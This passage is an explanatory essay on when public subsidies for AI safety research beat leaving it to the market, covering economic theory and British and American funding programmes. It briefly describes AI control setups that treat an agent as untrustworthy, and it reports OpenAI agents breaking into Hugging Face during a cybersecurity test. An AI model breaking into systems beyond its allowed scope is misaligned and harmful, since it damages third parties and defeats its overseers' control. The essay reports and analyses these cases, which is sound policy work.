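# Public subsidies for AI safety research: when they beat leaving it to the market

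## What is being subsidised, and compared with what

Public subsidies for AI safety research are payments, or other help with costs, that governments give to people who study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Possible harms include a chatbot giving bad medical advice, a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and a model acting against its operators' instructions. Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already do some of this research at their own expense, and charitable donors also pay for some.

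A government with, say, £10 million can spend it on safety research, or leave it with taxpayers and let developers, customers and donors decide how much safety research to pay for. To choose, the government needs some idea of what the money would buy and what would happen without it.

### Public goods, external benefits and subsidies

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can practicably stop people who haven't paid from using it. Street lighting is a public good because it meets both conditions. A sandwich is a private good, since only one person can eat it and the shop can keep it until someone pays. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that there are also mixed cases. Any country's boats can go after ocean fish, but a fish caught by one boat is lost to the others. Academic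 journals can be read by any number of people, though publishers can lock out those who don't subscribe.

An external benefit is a gain to people outside a transaction that the seller isn't paid for. For example, a beekeeper sells honey, but the bees also pollinate the orchard next door. The orchard's owner pays nothing for this, so the beekeeper has no reason to count the orchard's gain when deciding how many hives to keep.

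Safety research can have both features, but it does not always. If a developer finds a way to detect when a model is concealing something from its users and publishes the method, every other company can use it without using it up. While the developer keeps the method secret, it is more like the journal behind a subscription. The lower risk that results has both features whether or not the method is published. If the method helps to prevent an epidemic, people who have never used a chatbot benefit as much as the developer's best customer. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may under-provide safety for this reason, since a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit.

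A subsidy is public money, or help worth money, that makes an activity cheaper for whoever carries it out. A council that pays a bus company to keep a rural route open is subsidising the route. For research, the help comes in several forms:

- A grant is a sum for a stated project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, normally pays its alignment grants monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones, according to AISI's *How to apply*.
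- Matched funding is public money that depends on someone else paying as well. The US National Science Foundation, or NSF, put $75 million into open AI infrastructure for scientists alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. That project is not safety research, but it shows the arrangement.
- A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill according to what the company spends on research. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, mentions a proposal to give developers such credits for safety work.
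- Free computing power matters because large AI experiments are expensive to run. NSF began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives researchers and educators computing power and data, as the House Science Committee (2026) describes.
- A prize goes only to someone who solves a set problem. The British Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea.

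The form of a subsidy determines who picks the projects and who bears the loss when one fails. With a grant, officials pick the projects and taxpayers bear most of the loss. With a tax credit, the company claiming it picks its own projects. With a prize, competitors pay their own costs until one of them wins.

### What counts as safety research

Safety research is work meant to find, understand or reduce the harm AI systems can do, rather than to make them more capable. Four activities make up much of it.

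Researchers test models for dangerous abilities. AISI, for instance, measured how well models carry out cyberattacks, and compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has before an ability that one company controls becomes available to everyone.

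Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of the company's models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team amplified it, the model began to mention the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers hope to find the patterns behind deception or malice in the same way.

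Alignment research mainly aims to train models to behave as their makers intend. One project with public support, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, is at LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should leave less room for hidden aims.

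The fourth activity is monitoring models in use. For example, a company might let an AI agent edit its software while a second model reads every command before it runs and holds anything suspicious for a person to review. Researchers who work on such arrangements, often called AI control, assume that the agent may be untrustworthy and try to limit what it can do. AISI's *Our priority research areas* distinguishes between preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, which is the aim of AI control, and designing systems that do not attempt them.

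Safety and capability research overlap, and some publicly funded projects could be classed as either. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to study an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. A developer might well pay for that improvement without a subsidy.

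It also matters where the research happens. Researchers inside a developer can study unreleased models on the company's computers and quickly apply their findings to the product, but their employer decides what they study and publish. University and non-profit researchers are freer to choose their questions and report bad news, but they usually have less computing power and less access to the newest systems. Public institutes fall somewhere between. AISI tests leading systems before their public release and collaborates with the companies that make them, so researchers in a government laboratory can have some of an insider's access without working for a developer.

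Outside research can also cover subjects that a developer has no team for. AISI's grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. In the British government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, gave a similar reason for why the company supports outside work: "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches."

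### The hands-off baseline

The hands-off baseline is what would happen under ordinary law if governments aimed no public money at safety research. Nobody can observe this baseline, so it has to be predicted. Developers would still employ safety researchers for their own reasons, and donors would still give grants. The developer Thinking Machines needed no subsidy when, in August 2026, it offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits on its model-training service for safety work on open-weight models (Thinking Machines, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

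Some public money belongs in the baseline as well. A mathematician on a general university grant may decide to work on an alignment problem without asking permission. Britain and the United States give companies tax relief for research in any field, and a developer can claim it for eligible safety work. Neither kind of support is specific to safety, so both would continue if a government ended all its safety programmes.

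If a government gives £10 million to safety projects, and £6 million of that work would have gone ahead with other funding, the subsidy buys £4 million of new research. It also saves the other funders £6 million, which they may spend on more safety research or on something else. Economists call the share that becomes new research, here 40%, the subsidy's additionality. An official who compared the programme with no research at all would credit it with the full £10 million.

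Grant-makers know that they may fund research that would have happened anyway. AISI's Challenge Fund, which supports work on AI security and misuse, invites proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AISI, *Grants*). This condition probably screens out the most obvious cases, such as a project that already has a donor. It cannot do much more, because applicants know their other prospects better than AISI does and all have a reason to say their work depends on the grant.

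### Public programmes in 2025 and 2026

The best documented grant programme is AISI's Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced its first 60 grants. By then it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the average works out at about £450,000. Researchers at universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams could apply. AISI's list of eligible applicants does not mention large developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the funders.

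The taxpayer's share is therefore smaller than the headline figure of £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The project also offered £5 million in Amazon cloud credits at its launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). If those credits count towards the total, OpenAI and Amazon supplied nearly two-fifths of it, not counting contributions from Anthropic, Microsoft and the charities. How much credit the public programme deserves for this money again depends on the baseline. OpenAI might have given the £5.6 million to outside researchers anyway, or nothing without a government scheme to join. The British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but AISI now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely and expects to run other academic grants.

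Most of Britain's spending goes through AISI. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), set the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that, until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million over an unspecified number of years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute has a technical staff of over 100, and much of this money pays for its own work, so it is a subsidy only in a loose sense, but the comparison with the baseline still applies. The Challenge Fund's awards are much smaller, at £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and are open only to academic institutions and non-profits.

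The same October package contained £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This is mostly research that uses AI for protection rather than research on the dangers of AI systems, and counting it as safety research makes the British total far larger.

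American spending on the equivalent institute is lower. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency NIST, received $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks congressional appropriators for more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the current figure at $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. Congress had not settled fiscal 2027 funding by November, and a stopgap budget was due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

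The United States also has a new grant programme, AI Forge, which the defence research agency DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026. It covers interpretability, control and "adversarial robustness", meaning resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail. DARPA (2026) justifies it with something close to a baseline argument, that private industry underexplores many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because they lack an immediate commercial use. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), an article on a grant-finding site, reports that universities lead the programme and that awards range from $750,000 to $3 million. Developers join later, and DARPA (2026) describes the aim as reducing the risk of these lines of research until the companies can invest in them.

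Canada and the European Union work on a smaller scale. Canada opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and the institute helps fund the Alignment Project. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of advanced models, which is more a purchase of services than a subsidy.

Estimates of worldwide spending are rough. Fox estimated in March 2025 that companies, governments, universities and donors together spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, including $100 million for all the world's government safety institutes. The $100 million was probably too low even then, since AISI's budget for 2025/26 alone is about $88 million at the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In the British and American grant programmes, public money goes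 to researchers outside the large developers, and the developers contribute or are invited to invest. A tax credit specifically for developers' own safety research, of the kind Fox mentions, would instead direct public money to the developers.

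## The case for leaving safety research to the market

People who would leave safety research to the market can concede that it may not supply the ideal amount and still argue that a government would do no better, because officials know too little about the research and have interests of their own. Much of the economic reasoning comes from three papers published between 1945 and 1969, one each by Friedrich Hayek, Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz. None is about AI, and only Demsetz's deals with paying for research.

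### Prices and local knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can use its resources well when the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin or switch to a substitute without needing to know why. No official has to work out who can most easily do without it. Hayek doubted that an official could, because so much depends on details that never reach a central office, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

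Safety research can depend on details that only people close to the work know. An engineer at a developer may know that a model behaved oddly in yesterday's test and that some of the company's chips are idle until Monday, and can start an experiment that afternoon. An official reading grant applications knows neither fact, and a researcher whose grant depends on agreed milestones may have to ask permission before changing direction.

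But much of the knowledge that safety research needs is scientific, and Hayek made a partial exception for science. He wrote that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, although someone would still have to choose them.

A bigger difficulty is that a price reflects only what buyers are willing to pay for. Tin users economise because other buyers bid up the price. People who would be safer from an engineered epidemic make no bid to the developer whose research protects them, so the developer cannot learn from a price what that protection is worth. Hayek's argument therefore bears more on how a government should pay for safety research than on whether it should. It supports prizes and tax credits, which leave the choice of method to the people doing the work, over grants for projects that officials select.

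### Bargaining between the people affected

Economists of Coase's time generally wanted the state to tax, restrain or hold liable any business that harmed others. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the business and the people it harmed could settle the matter themselves once the law made clear who had which rights.

In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher will keep the third steer only if it earns more than $3 after other costs. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it is worth more than the crops it destroys, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of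 the herd.

Such bargains can occur where economists assume there are none. Apple growers pay beekeepers to put hives in their orchards, even though beekeeping is a standard example of an external benefit. Rushton (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Public Funding for the Arts*, takes this point from the economist Steven Cheung and concludes that the benefit to growers is no reason to subsidise beekeepers. A bank buying an AI agent can likewise ask the developer for extra tests and pay a higher price to cover them.

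Even a public good may not need government if few people share it. Rushton imagines three flatmates whose microwave has broken. If one seldom uses it, she might pay 10% of the cost of a new one while the others pay 45% each. In a city, the same negotiation becomes impossible, partly because it takes too long and partly because people pretend not to care in the hope that others will pay.

AI safety can affect far more people than live in a city. If a £10 million research project lowered the risk of a pandemic for all 8 billion people in the world, each person's equal share of the cost would be about an eighth of a penny. Finding each person, agreeing a price and collecting the money would cost far more than that.

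Coase knew that bargaining has costs. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to help where a problem affected many people, as smoke usually does. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, calls the costless bargains in Coase's paper a "convenient fiction" for exposing errors in the standard theory. Coase concluded that markets, companies and governments all have costs, and that economists should study how each handles a problem in practice. He also listed doing nothing as an option, which will sometimes be the cheapest.

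AI itself might make bargaining easier. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone will have an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.) In one example, a delivery truck either pays a small fee to drive past the home of a child with asthma or takes another street. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within moments and set a price for accepting a factory's extra emissions.

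The harms in these examples have a known source and a fairly predictable size, but nobody can say with much confidence how far a particular interpretability project would lower the chance of a catastrophe, so the agents would have little to base an offer on. People would also need to trust the agents before letting them make contracts, and making agents trustworthy is one aim of safety research. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* criticises Krier's essay for seeming to put off better coordination until much more capable AI arrives. The delay matters more for safety research, because some of it has to be done before the agents that would pay for it exist.

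### Comparing two imperfect institutions

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government, or another body that doesn't seek a profit, should finance research. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) objected that Arrow had examined the market closely and then largely assumed that the government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, likens this to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

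Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing a real market with an ideal. He named three mistakes that this encourages, including the assumption that government would do better wherever the market falls short. For example, evidence that developers keep useful safety methods secret shows a fault in the market, but it doesn't show that officials would pick useful projects.

People also forget that improvements cost money, a mistake Demsetz called the fallacy of the free lunch. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it would cost too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Similarly, a developer is being sensible if it skips a £2 million test that would prevent £1 million of damage. But this defence works only if the developer counts all the damage. If the test would also prevent £5 million of damage to people who aren't its customers, skipping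 it leaves society £4 million worse off.

Finally, officials share traits that critics complain about in markets. Arrow thought that fear of risk held back private research. Demsetz answered that government employees dislike risk too, and that politicians put off improving the postal service for fear of losing votes if postal workers lost their jobs. An official who may have to defend a failed grant to a parliamentary committee could well prefer a low-risk project to a bold one.

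People who prefer the market also have to examine its faults. Listing the problems with government grants does not show that donors would do better. The FTX Future Fund was giving money to AI safety when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022, and some researchers never received the grants it had promised them. The following year, a philanthropic programme called Lightspeed Grants had about $5 million to give away and received around 600 applications for a total of about $150 million. Many of the projects may have been weak, but it would be hard to argue from those figures that donors were already paying for everything worthwhile.

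Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a similar choice between flawed institutions in AI regulation. Governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, but if they leave technical standards to industry, private companies make decisions about values that ought to belong to the public. Research funding has a version of this problem because officials have more reason than a developer's staff to care about people who will never buy the product, although they know less about its models.

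### The interests of officials and recipients

Epstein, in *Free Markets*, argues that nobody has "the knowledge or the selflessness" to settle important matters on other people's behalf. He is criticising collective ownership of industry, a much bigger undertaking than a grant programme, but both objections also come up in arguments about subsidies. Hayek's paper deals with the lack of knowledge, while public choice theory deals with the lack of selflessness, assuming that politicians, officials and voters pursue their own interests, much as economists assume buyers and sellers do.

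In a 1988 textbook discussed by the Fraser Institute, the economist Joseph Stiglitz noted that most of the benefit of American rice subsidies went to rich farmers. A flat payment to each farmer would have been less wasteful, because it would give nobody a reason to grow extra rice. Stiglitz thought the political problem with a flat payment was that it would reveal who was getting the money. Politicians could favour a tax credit for AI developers for the same reason, since a direct payment to OpenAI would be harder to defend.

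Subsidies can also continue after the reasons for them have gone, because the people who gain care much more than the people who pay. Even if taxpayers had supplied all of the Alignment Project's £27 million, the cost would have been about 40p for each person in Britain, while the average grant was about £450,000. Few taxpayers will write to their MP about 40p, but a research group that employs three people on a grant will work hard to get it renewed, whether or not the research is producing useful results.

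The British evidence for this argument is mixed so far. The Alignment Project's promised second round now looks unlikely, so at least one scheme wasn't renewed automatically. AISI, however, has funding for years ahead. That funding may be justified, but the institute's staff would have had an interest in it even if it weren't.

Company managers can be self-interested too, and one whose bonus depends on a product launch has little reason to commission a study that might delay it. Competitors can take customers from a developer that spends badly, and Coase pointed out that a government agency faces no such check. But competition punishes waste that customers notice, and a rival can't easily win customers by protecting other people from risks that the customers don't bear.

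### The hands-off view in AI policy

Most of today's advocates of a hands-off policy for AI argue against regulation and say little about research grants. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, label the position "Let the Market Handle It" and name Adam Thierer as one of its defenders. In his testimony to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) urged lawmakers to keep out European-style regulation and quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". The same objection could apply to research grants, because large universities have offices to handle the applications.

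*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) makes the case in more detail. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, opposed a plan for the government to approve new models before release. He pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, which in the company's own tests proved very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Without being legally required to, Anthropic held the model back from the public and gave Amazon, Google and a few others access through Project Glasswing so that they could improve their defences. Lyons argues that developers know their own models best and have "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police", which lawsuits reinforce.

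Project Glasswing resembles one of Coase's bargains because a small number of companies had a lot to lose and Anthropic could deal with them directly. The same incentives may not protect people who don't deal with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI knew its agents better than any outsider did and had plenty of reason to avoid the embarrassment, but it didn't prevent the attack. Another problem is that Lyons relies on lawsuits, and courts can award damages only after someone has been harmed. Learning from harm in this way is probably acceptable for bad medical advice, but not for an epidemic.

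Developers have commercial reasons to invest in safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that a reputation for safety has helped Anthropic win business customers. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that companies act on safety mainly because unsafe products bring lawsuits, fines, departing staff and nervous investors. Some of these incentives depend on the state, because courts impose the damages and regulators impose the fines. Competition can also discourage investment in safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models and gave its competitors' behaviour as a reason.

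Outside funding for safety research may achieve little if developers already have strong commercial incentives to do it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face attack, assumes that a developer pays for safety research until another dollar would earn more elsewhere in the business. If outside researchers then do similar work for free, the developer's next safety dollar earns less, so the developer can cut its safety budget and end up about as safe as before. The post makes exceptions for research that the developer had little commercial reason to do, such as more ambitious approaches to alignment. The argument applies to donations as much as to tax money, and how much developers actually cut back needs to be measured.

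The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* comes closer to opposing subsidies directly. It criticises a White House proposal for grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI, arguing that the technology will succeed without them. This is a good argument about adoption, because a bakery that saves money by using AI keeps most of the saving. It doesn't apply to research that mainly benefits people who neither buy nor sell it.

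### Whether public money would spoil the field

Some alignment researchers would rather have no funding than public funding, because they fear that a large government programme would fill the field with poor work.

Critics of subsidies usually compare safety research to cancer research. Politicians spend heavily on cancer, but cancer drugs fail in clinical trials more often than drugs for other diseases. The critics suspect that much of the extra research adds little. The damage could go beyond wasted money, because ordinary researchers, rather than the best ones, largely determine which work becomes influential. If most of them are doing useless projects, they will come to judge success by standards that suit those projects. Newcomers then learn the wrong methods, and officials who seek expert advice will probably consult a bad expert. Psychology had a similar problem before researchers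 discovered how many well-known results they couldn't reproduce.

Alignment could be more vulnerable than medicine. A clinical trial eventually shows whether a cancer drug works, but researchers have no comparable way to test whether a method would control a system more capable than any they have built. Politicians can't judge the work directly either, but the field's early donors at least understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was popular. The critics also worry that some projects funded as safety research would make models more capable.

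Others in the field have replied that the complaint is about spending large sums on a hard problem, so it would apply to private money too. Private grant-makers often judge applicants on superficial signs of quality. Universities have long supported specialised research that politicians don't understand. France publicly funds many permanent posts for mathematicians, and it has won almost as many Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, as the United States.

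The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain a correct proof about a model that has nothing to do with real AI systems. Machine learning may be a better comparison. It is a huge field with a lot of public funding, and it has progressed rapidly, partly because experiments quickly show whether an idea works. Interpretability researchers can run experiments too. The critics answer that if funders favour work with quick results, researchers will crowd into it and neglect the dangers that are hardest to test for.

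The cancer evidence is ambiguous. Cancer drugs may fail more often because cancer is harder to treat, or because doctors will try riskier drugs on patients who have few other options. The critics also had in mind a much larger programme, something like $100 billion a year, which is nearly 3,000 times the Alignment Project's total of £27 million. AISI was selective, funding fewer than one in ten applications, though its reviewers could still have chosen badly. A government that wanted to spend far more would have to find enough people who could tell good work from bad.

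### What supporters of a subsidy have to show

Demsetz did not claim that the market funds research in the best possible way. He wrote of a better alternative to private insurance, "There may well be such an arrangement, but Arrow has not demonstrated it" (quoted on the blog Farmer Hayek, 2015). The Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) likewise treats a market failure as a starting point for examining real institutions, and does not conclude that Demsetz showed every policy fails.

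A supporter of a particular AI safety subsidy has to show that it improves on what would probably happen without it. The Alignment Project's grant to Silverstein and Ganguli is fairly hard to defend in this way because a developer might pay for their optimiser if it speeds up training. AISI would need reason to think that the work would otherwise have happened later, in secret, or not at all. It would also need to expect enough extra safety to justify the tax and any help the project gives to capabilities.

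Supporters of subsidizing research on how countries could verify an AI treaty would find it easier to show that developers won't fund the work, since no developer can sell the result to its customers. They would still have to explain why donors wouldn't pay for it and why a government would use it. Opponents who want to cancel an existing grant also need to say who, if anyone, would take over the work.

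## The case for subsidy where the market pays too little

Economists who support research subsidies generally accept that markets supply most things in about the right amount. Rushton uses haircuts in Bloomington, Indiana, to explain why. If a haircut costs $24, people buy them until one more is worth less than $24 to them, and barbers offer them until the time and trouble of giving one more is worth over $24 to them. The customer pays for the haircut and gets nearly all the benefit, so the city has no good reason to order more haircuts or fewer.

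AI safety research protects people who don't pay for it, and the economic case for a subsidy depends on working out how large that benefit is. Heilbrun and Gray observe in *Should the government subsidize the arts?* that economists largely agree about which market failures justify which kinds of government help, and argue mostly about whether a particular industry has them. Their other ground for subsidy, that some people are too poor to buy a fair share, hardly applies here because nobody buys interpretability research for personal use.

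### Adding up everyone's benefit

Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should have in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). Only one person gets each haircut, so only that person's benefit has to match the price. Many people share each unit of a public good, so Samuelson added their benefits together. Society should keep buying until the next unit is worth only just as much, to everybody combined, as it costs:

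marginal benefit to person 1 + marginal benefit to person 2 + … = marginal cost

"Marginal" means "of one more unit". Suppose Ann, Bashir and Carol live on an unlit private lane, and a lamp costs £100. Each extra lamp is worth less to them than the one before.

| | Ann | Bashir | Carol | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lamp | £120 | £70 | £50 | £240 |
| Second lamp | £60 | £50 | £30 | £140 |
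| Third lamp | £40 | £30 | £20 | £90 |

Ann buys one lamp for £100 because it is worth £120 to her. She doesn't buy a second, which would be worth only £60 to her. Bashir and Carol already have the light from Ann's lamp, and neither would pay £100 for more. The lane therefore ends up with one lamp, although a second would be worth £140 to the three of them together. A third would be worth only £90 to them, so they ought to have two.

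By Samuelson's condition, safety research should continue until the cost of doing more exceeds the combined benefit to everyone. Developers mostly weigh the benefit to themselves, so they will do some safety research but stop too soon. A government that pays for the research they would have done anyway gets no additional research for its money.

Paying for a public good out of taxes creates losers. If the council puts up the second lamp and charges each household a third of the cost, Carol pays £33 for something worth £30 to her. Economists usually approve anyway, because Ann and Bashir gain enough to compensate Carol and still come out ahead. This rule, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. Rushton gives Nicholas Kaldor's own example, Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. Cheaper grain cost landlords money, but national income rose, so the people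 who gained could have compensated them.

Countries, like neighbours, can leave each other to pay. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a country may spend too little on AI safety because it expects to benefit from what others spend. A country with enough at stake might pay anyway, as Ann did. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers could be such members for AI safety. But a great power that counts only its own benefits will still spend too little, for the same reason that Ann stopped at one lamp.

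### Paying for the external benefit

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed that if an activity benefits outsiders, the government should pay whoever carries it out an amount equal to that benefit.

A hypothetical developer is deciding how many rounds of safety testing to run on a new model. Each round costs £100,000. The first saves the developer £140,000 in lawsuits and lost customers, the second £110,000, the third £80,000 and the fourth £50,000. Each round also prevents £40,000 of expected harm to people who aren't customers.

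Without a subsidy, the developer stops after two rounds of testing. A third would cost £100,000 and be worth £120,000 to everyone affected, but the developer would lose money on it. If the government pays £40,000 a round, the developer's cost falls to £60,000 and it runs the third. It still skips the fourth, which would be worth only £90,000 in all, less than the full £100,000 cost. The official in charge doesn't need to know how much testing is enough or what it is worth to the company.

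The official did have to know the external benefit. If the government had guessed £60,000 instead of £40,000, the developer would have run the fourth round and wasted £10,000. The error would probably be larger for AI, because researchers who study catastrophic risks can disagree about the probabilities by a factor of ten or more.

The subsidy also costs more than it first appears to. The government pays £120,000 for three rounds, two of which would have happened anyway. The developer's own spending on testing falls from £200,000 to £180,000, so £100,000 of the subsidy becomes added research and £20,000 ends up with the developer. Suppose that raising each £1 of tax does another 30p of damage to the economy. Raising £120,000 then does £36,000 of damage, which is more than the £20,000 gain, so in this example the country ends up worse off even though the subsidy produces exactly the right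 amount of testing.

A more targeted subsidy would pay only for testing beyond what the developer had already planned. An offer of £25,000 for the third round alone would be enough, and the tax to fund it would do only £7,500 of damage. But the developer would then have an incentive to claim that it had planned only one round. A tax on harm, or liability for it, could also encourage testing without using public money.

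### Research that rivals can copy

Even research that protects only a company's own customers can be underfunded, because competitors may use the results without paying for them. Richard Nelson, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), argued that companies have particular trouble profiting from basic research, since nobody knows in advance what it will be good for. A soap company might pay for a discovery in chemistry that turns out to be useful mainly to dye makers. Nelson expected companies with more varied products to fund more basic research, because an unexpected discovery is more likely to be useful to at least one of their businesses. By this reasoning, Google has more to gain from an open-ended study of how neural networks work than a start-up with a single chatbot.

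Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), whose conclusions Demsetz later criticized, gave a more general account. Once somebody has discovered a method, letting another person use it costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone can use it for free. But inventors who have to give their discoveries away can't recover the cost of making them. Patents and secrecy let inventors charge for a method, but this keeps out some people who could have used it.

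Arrow also noticed that knowledge is hard to sell. Suppose a developer finds a change to training that stops models from hiding their mistakes, and offers it to a competitor for £5 million. The competitor can't judge whether the change is worth that much without hearing what it is, but after hearing it, the competitor no longer needs to buy it.

A grant for published research avoids these difficulties because it pays the researcher in advance and lets everyone use the result. Demsetz's objection, that officials may choose the wrong research, still applies.

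Copying may discourage safety research less than it discourages other research. A developer that discovers how to make models smarter wants to keep the discovery from its rivals, but it may be happy for them to copy a way to stop agents breaking into other companies' computers, since an accident at any developer could bring new laws for all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both help to fund the Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers, so they evidently don't insist on keeping all safety research to themselves. But a developer that is willing to share safety research may not be willing to pay for it. As Blomquist and colleagues note, a company can benefit from other companies' safety work while bearing none of the cost, and each may prefer that someone else go first.

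### Two gaps and the research that would fill them

Developers have two separate reasons to spend too little on safety research. They aren't paid for preventing harm to outsiders (the protection gap), and they aren't paid when rivals use their findings (the copying gap). A project can have either gap, both or neither.

| | Rivals can easily copy the result | Rivals can't easily copy the result |
|---|---|---|
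| Mostly protects customers | A general way to stop chatbots inventing medical facts | Correcting errors in one shop's customer-service bot |
| Mostly protects outsiders | A method for detecting that a model is hiding something | Testing one unreleased model for help with biological weapons |

Fixing the shop's bot needs no subsidy. If the bot promises refunds the shop doesn't offer, the shop loses money, so it will pay its supplier to correct the problem.

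A general method for stopping chatbots from inventing medical facts would be valuable to every company that sells one, and each may hope that another will find it. A government can fill this copying gap by funding early, general research and requiring recipients to publish the results. Without that requirement, the subsidy would be pointless, because recipients could keep the work secret. Government may not be needed, though, because only a handful of large developers would have to agree to share the cost, and they can easily contact each other and draw up a contract.

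Testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make biological weapons produces little that a rival could use, since the results describe only that model. Nearly all the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise have been in danger. A standard university grant won't get this testing done, because university researchers don't have access to the model. The government has to pay the developer to do the testing, require it to do so, or arrange access for a public institute such as AISI.

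The case for public money is strongest for work that falls into both gaps, such as detecting hidden aims. But if no developer adopts the detection method after it is published, the grant has closed the copying gap without protecting anyone. Adoption may slow a product down or make it more expensive, and a developer that had too little reason to pay for the research may also have too little reason to use it.

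Publishing everything can also be unwise. Blomquist and colleagues describe a conflict between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of AI capabilities with military uses. A paper on how researchers got past a model's safeguards helps other developers repair theirs, but it also helps attackers target models that haven't been repaired. A funder could give such results only to developers and public institutes, but this would leave out independent researchers who might have improved on them.

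### A test for a subsidy

A gap in the market shows that more research could be worthwhile. Whether a particular subsidy is worth its cost depends on three numbers.

- *a* is additionality, the share of the subsidy that becomes new research.
- *b* is the benefit to society from each £1 of added research. If *b* is 3, a £1 million project produces benefits worth £3 million.
- *L* is the extra cost of public funds, meaning the economic loss from raising £1 of tax, over and above the £1 itself. A tax on wages, for instance, persuades some people to work less, and society loses what they would have produced.

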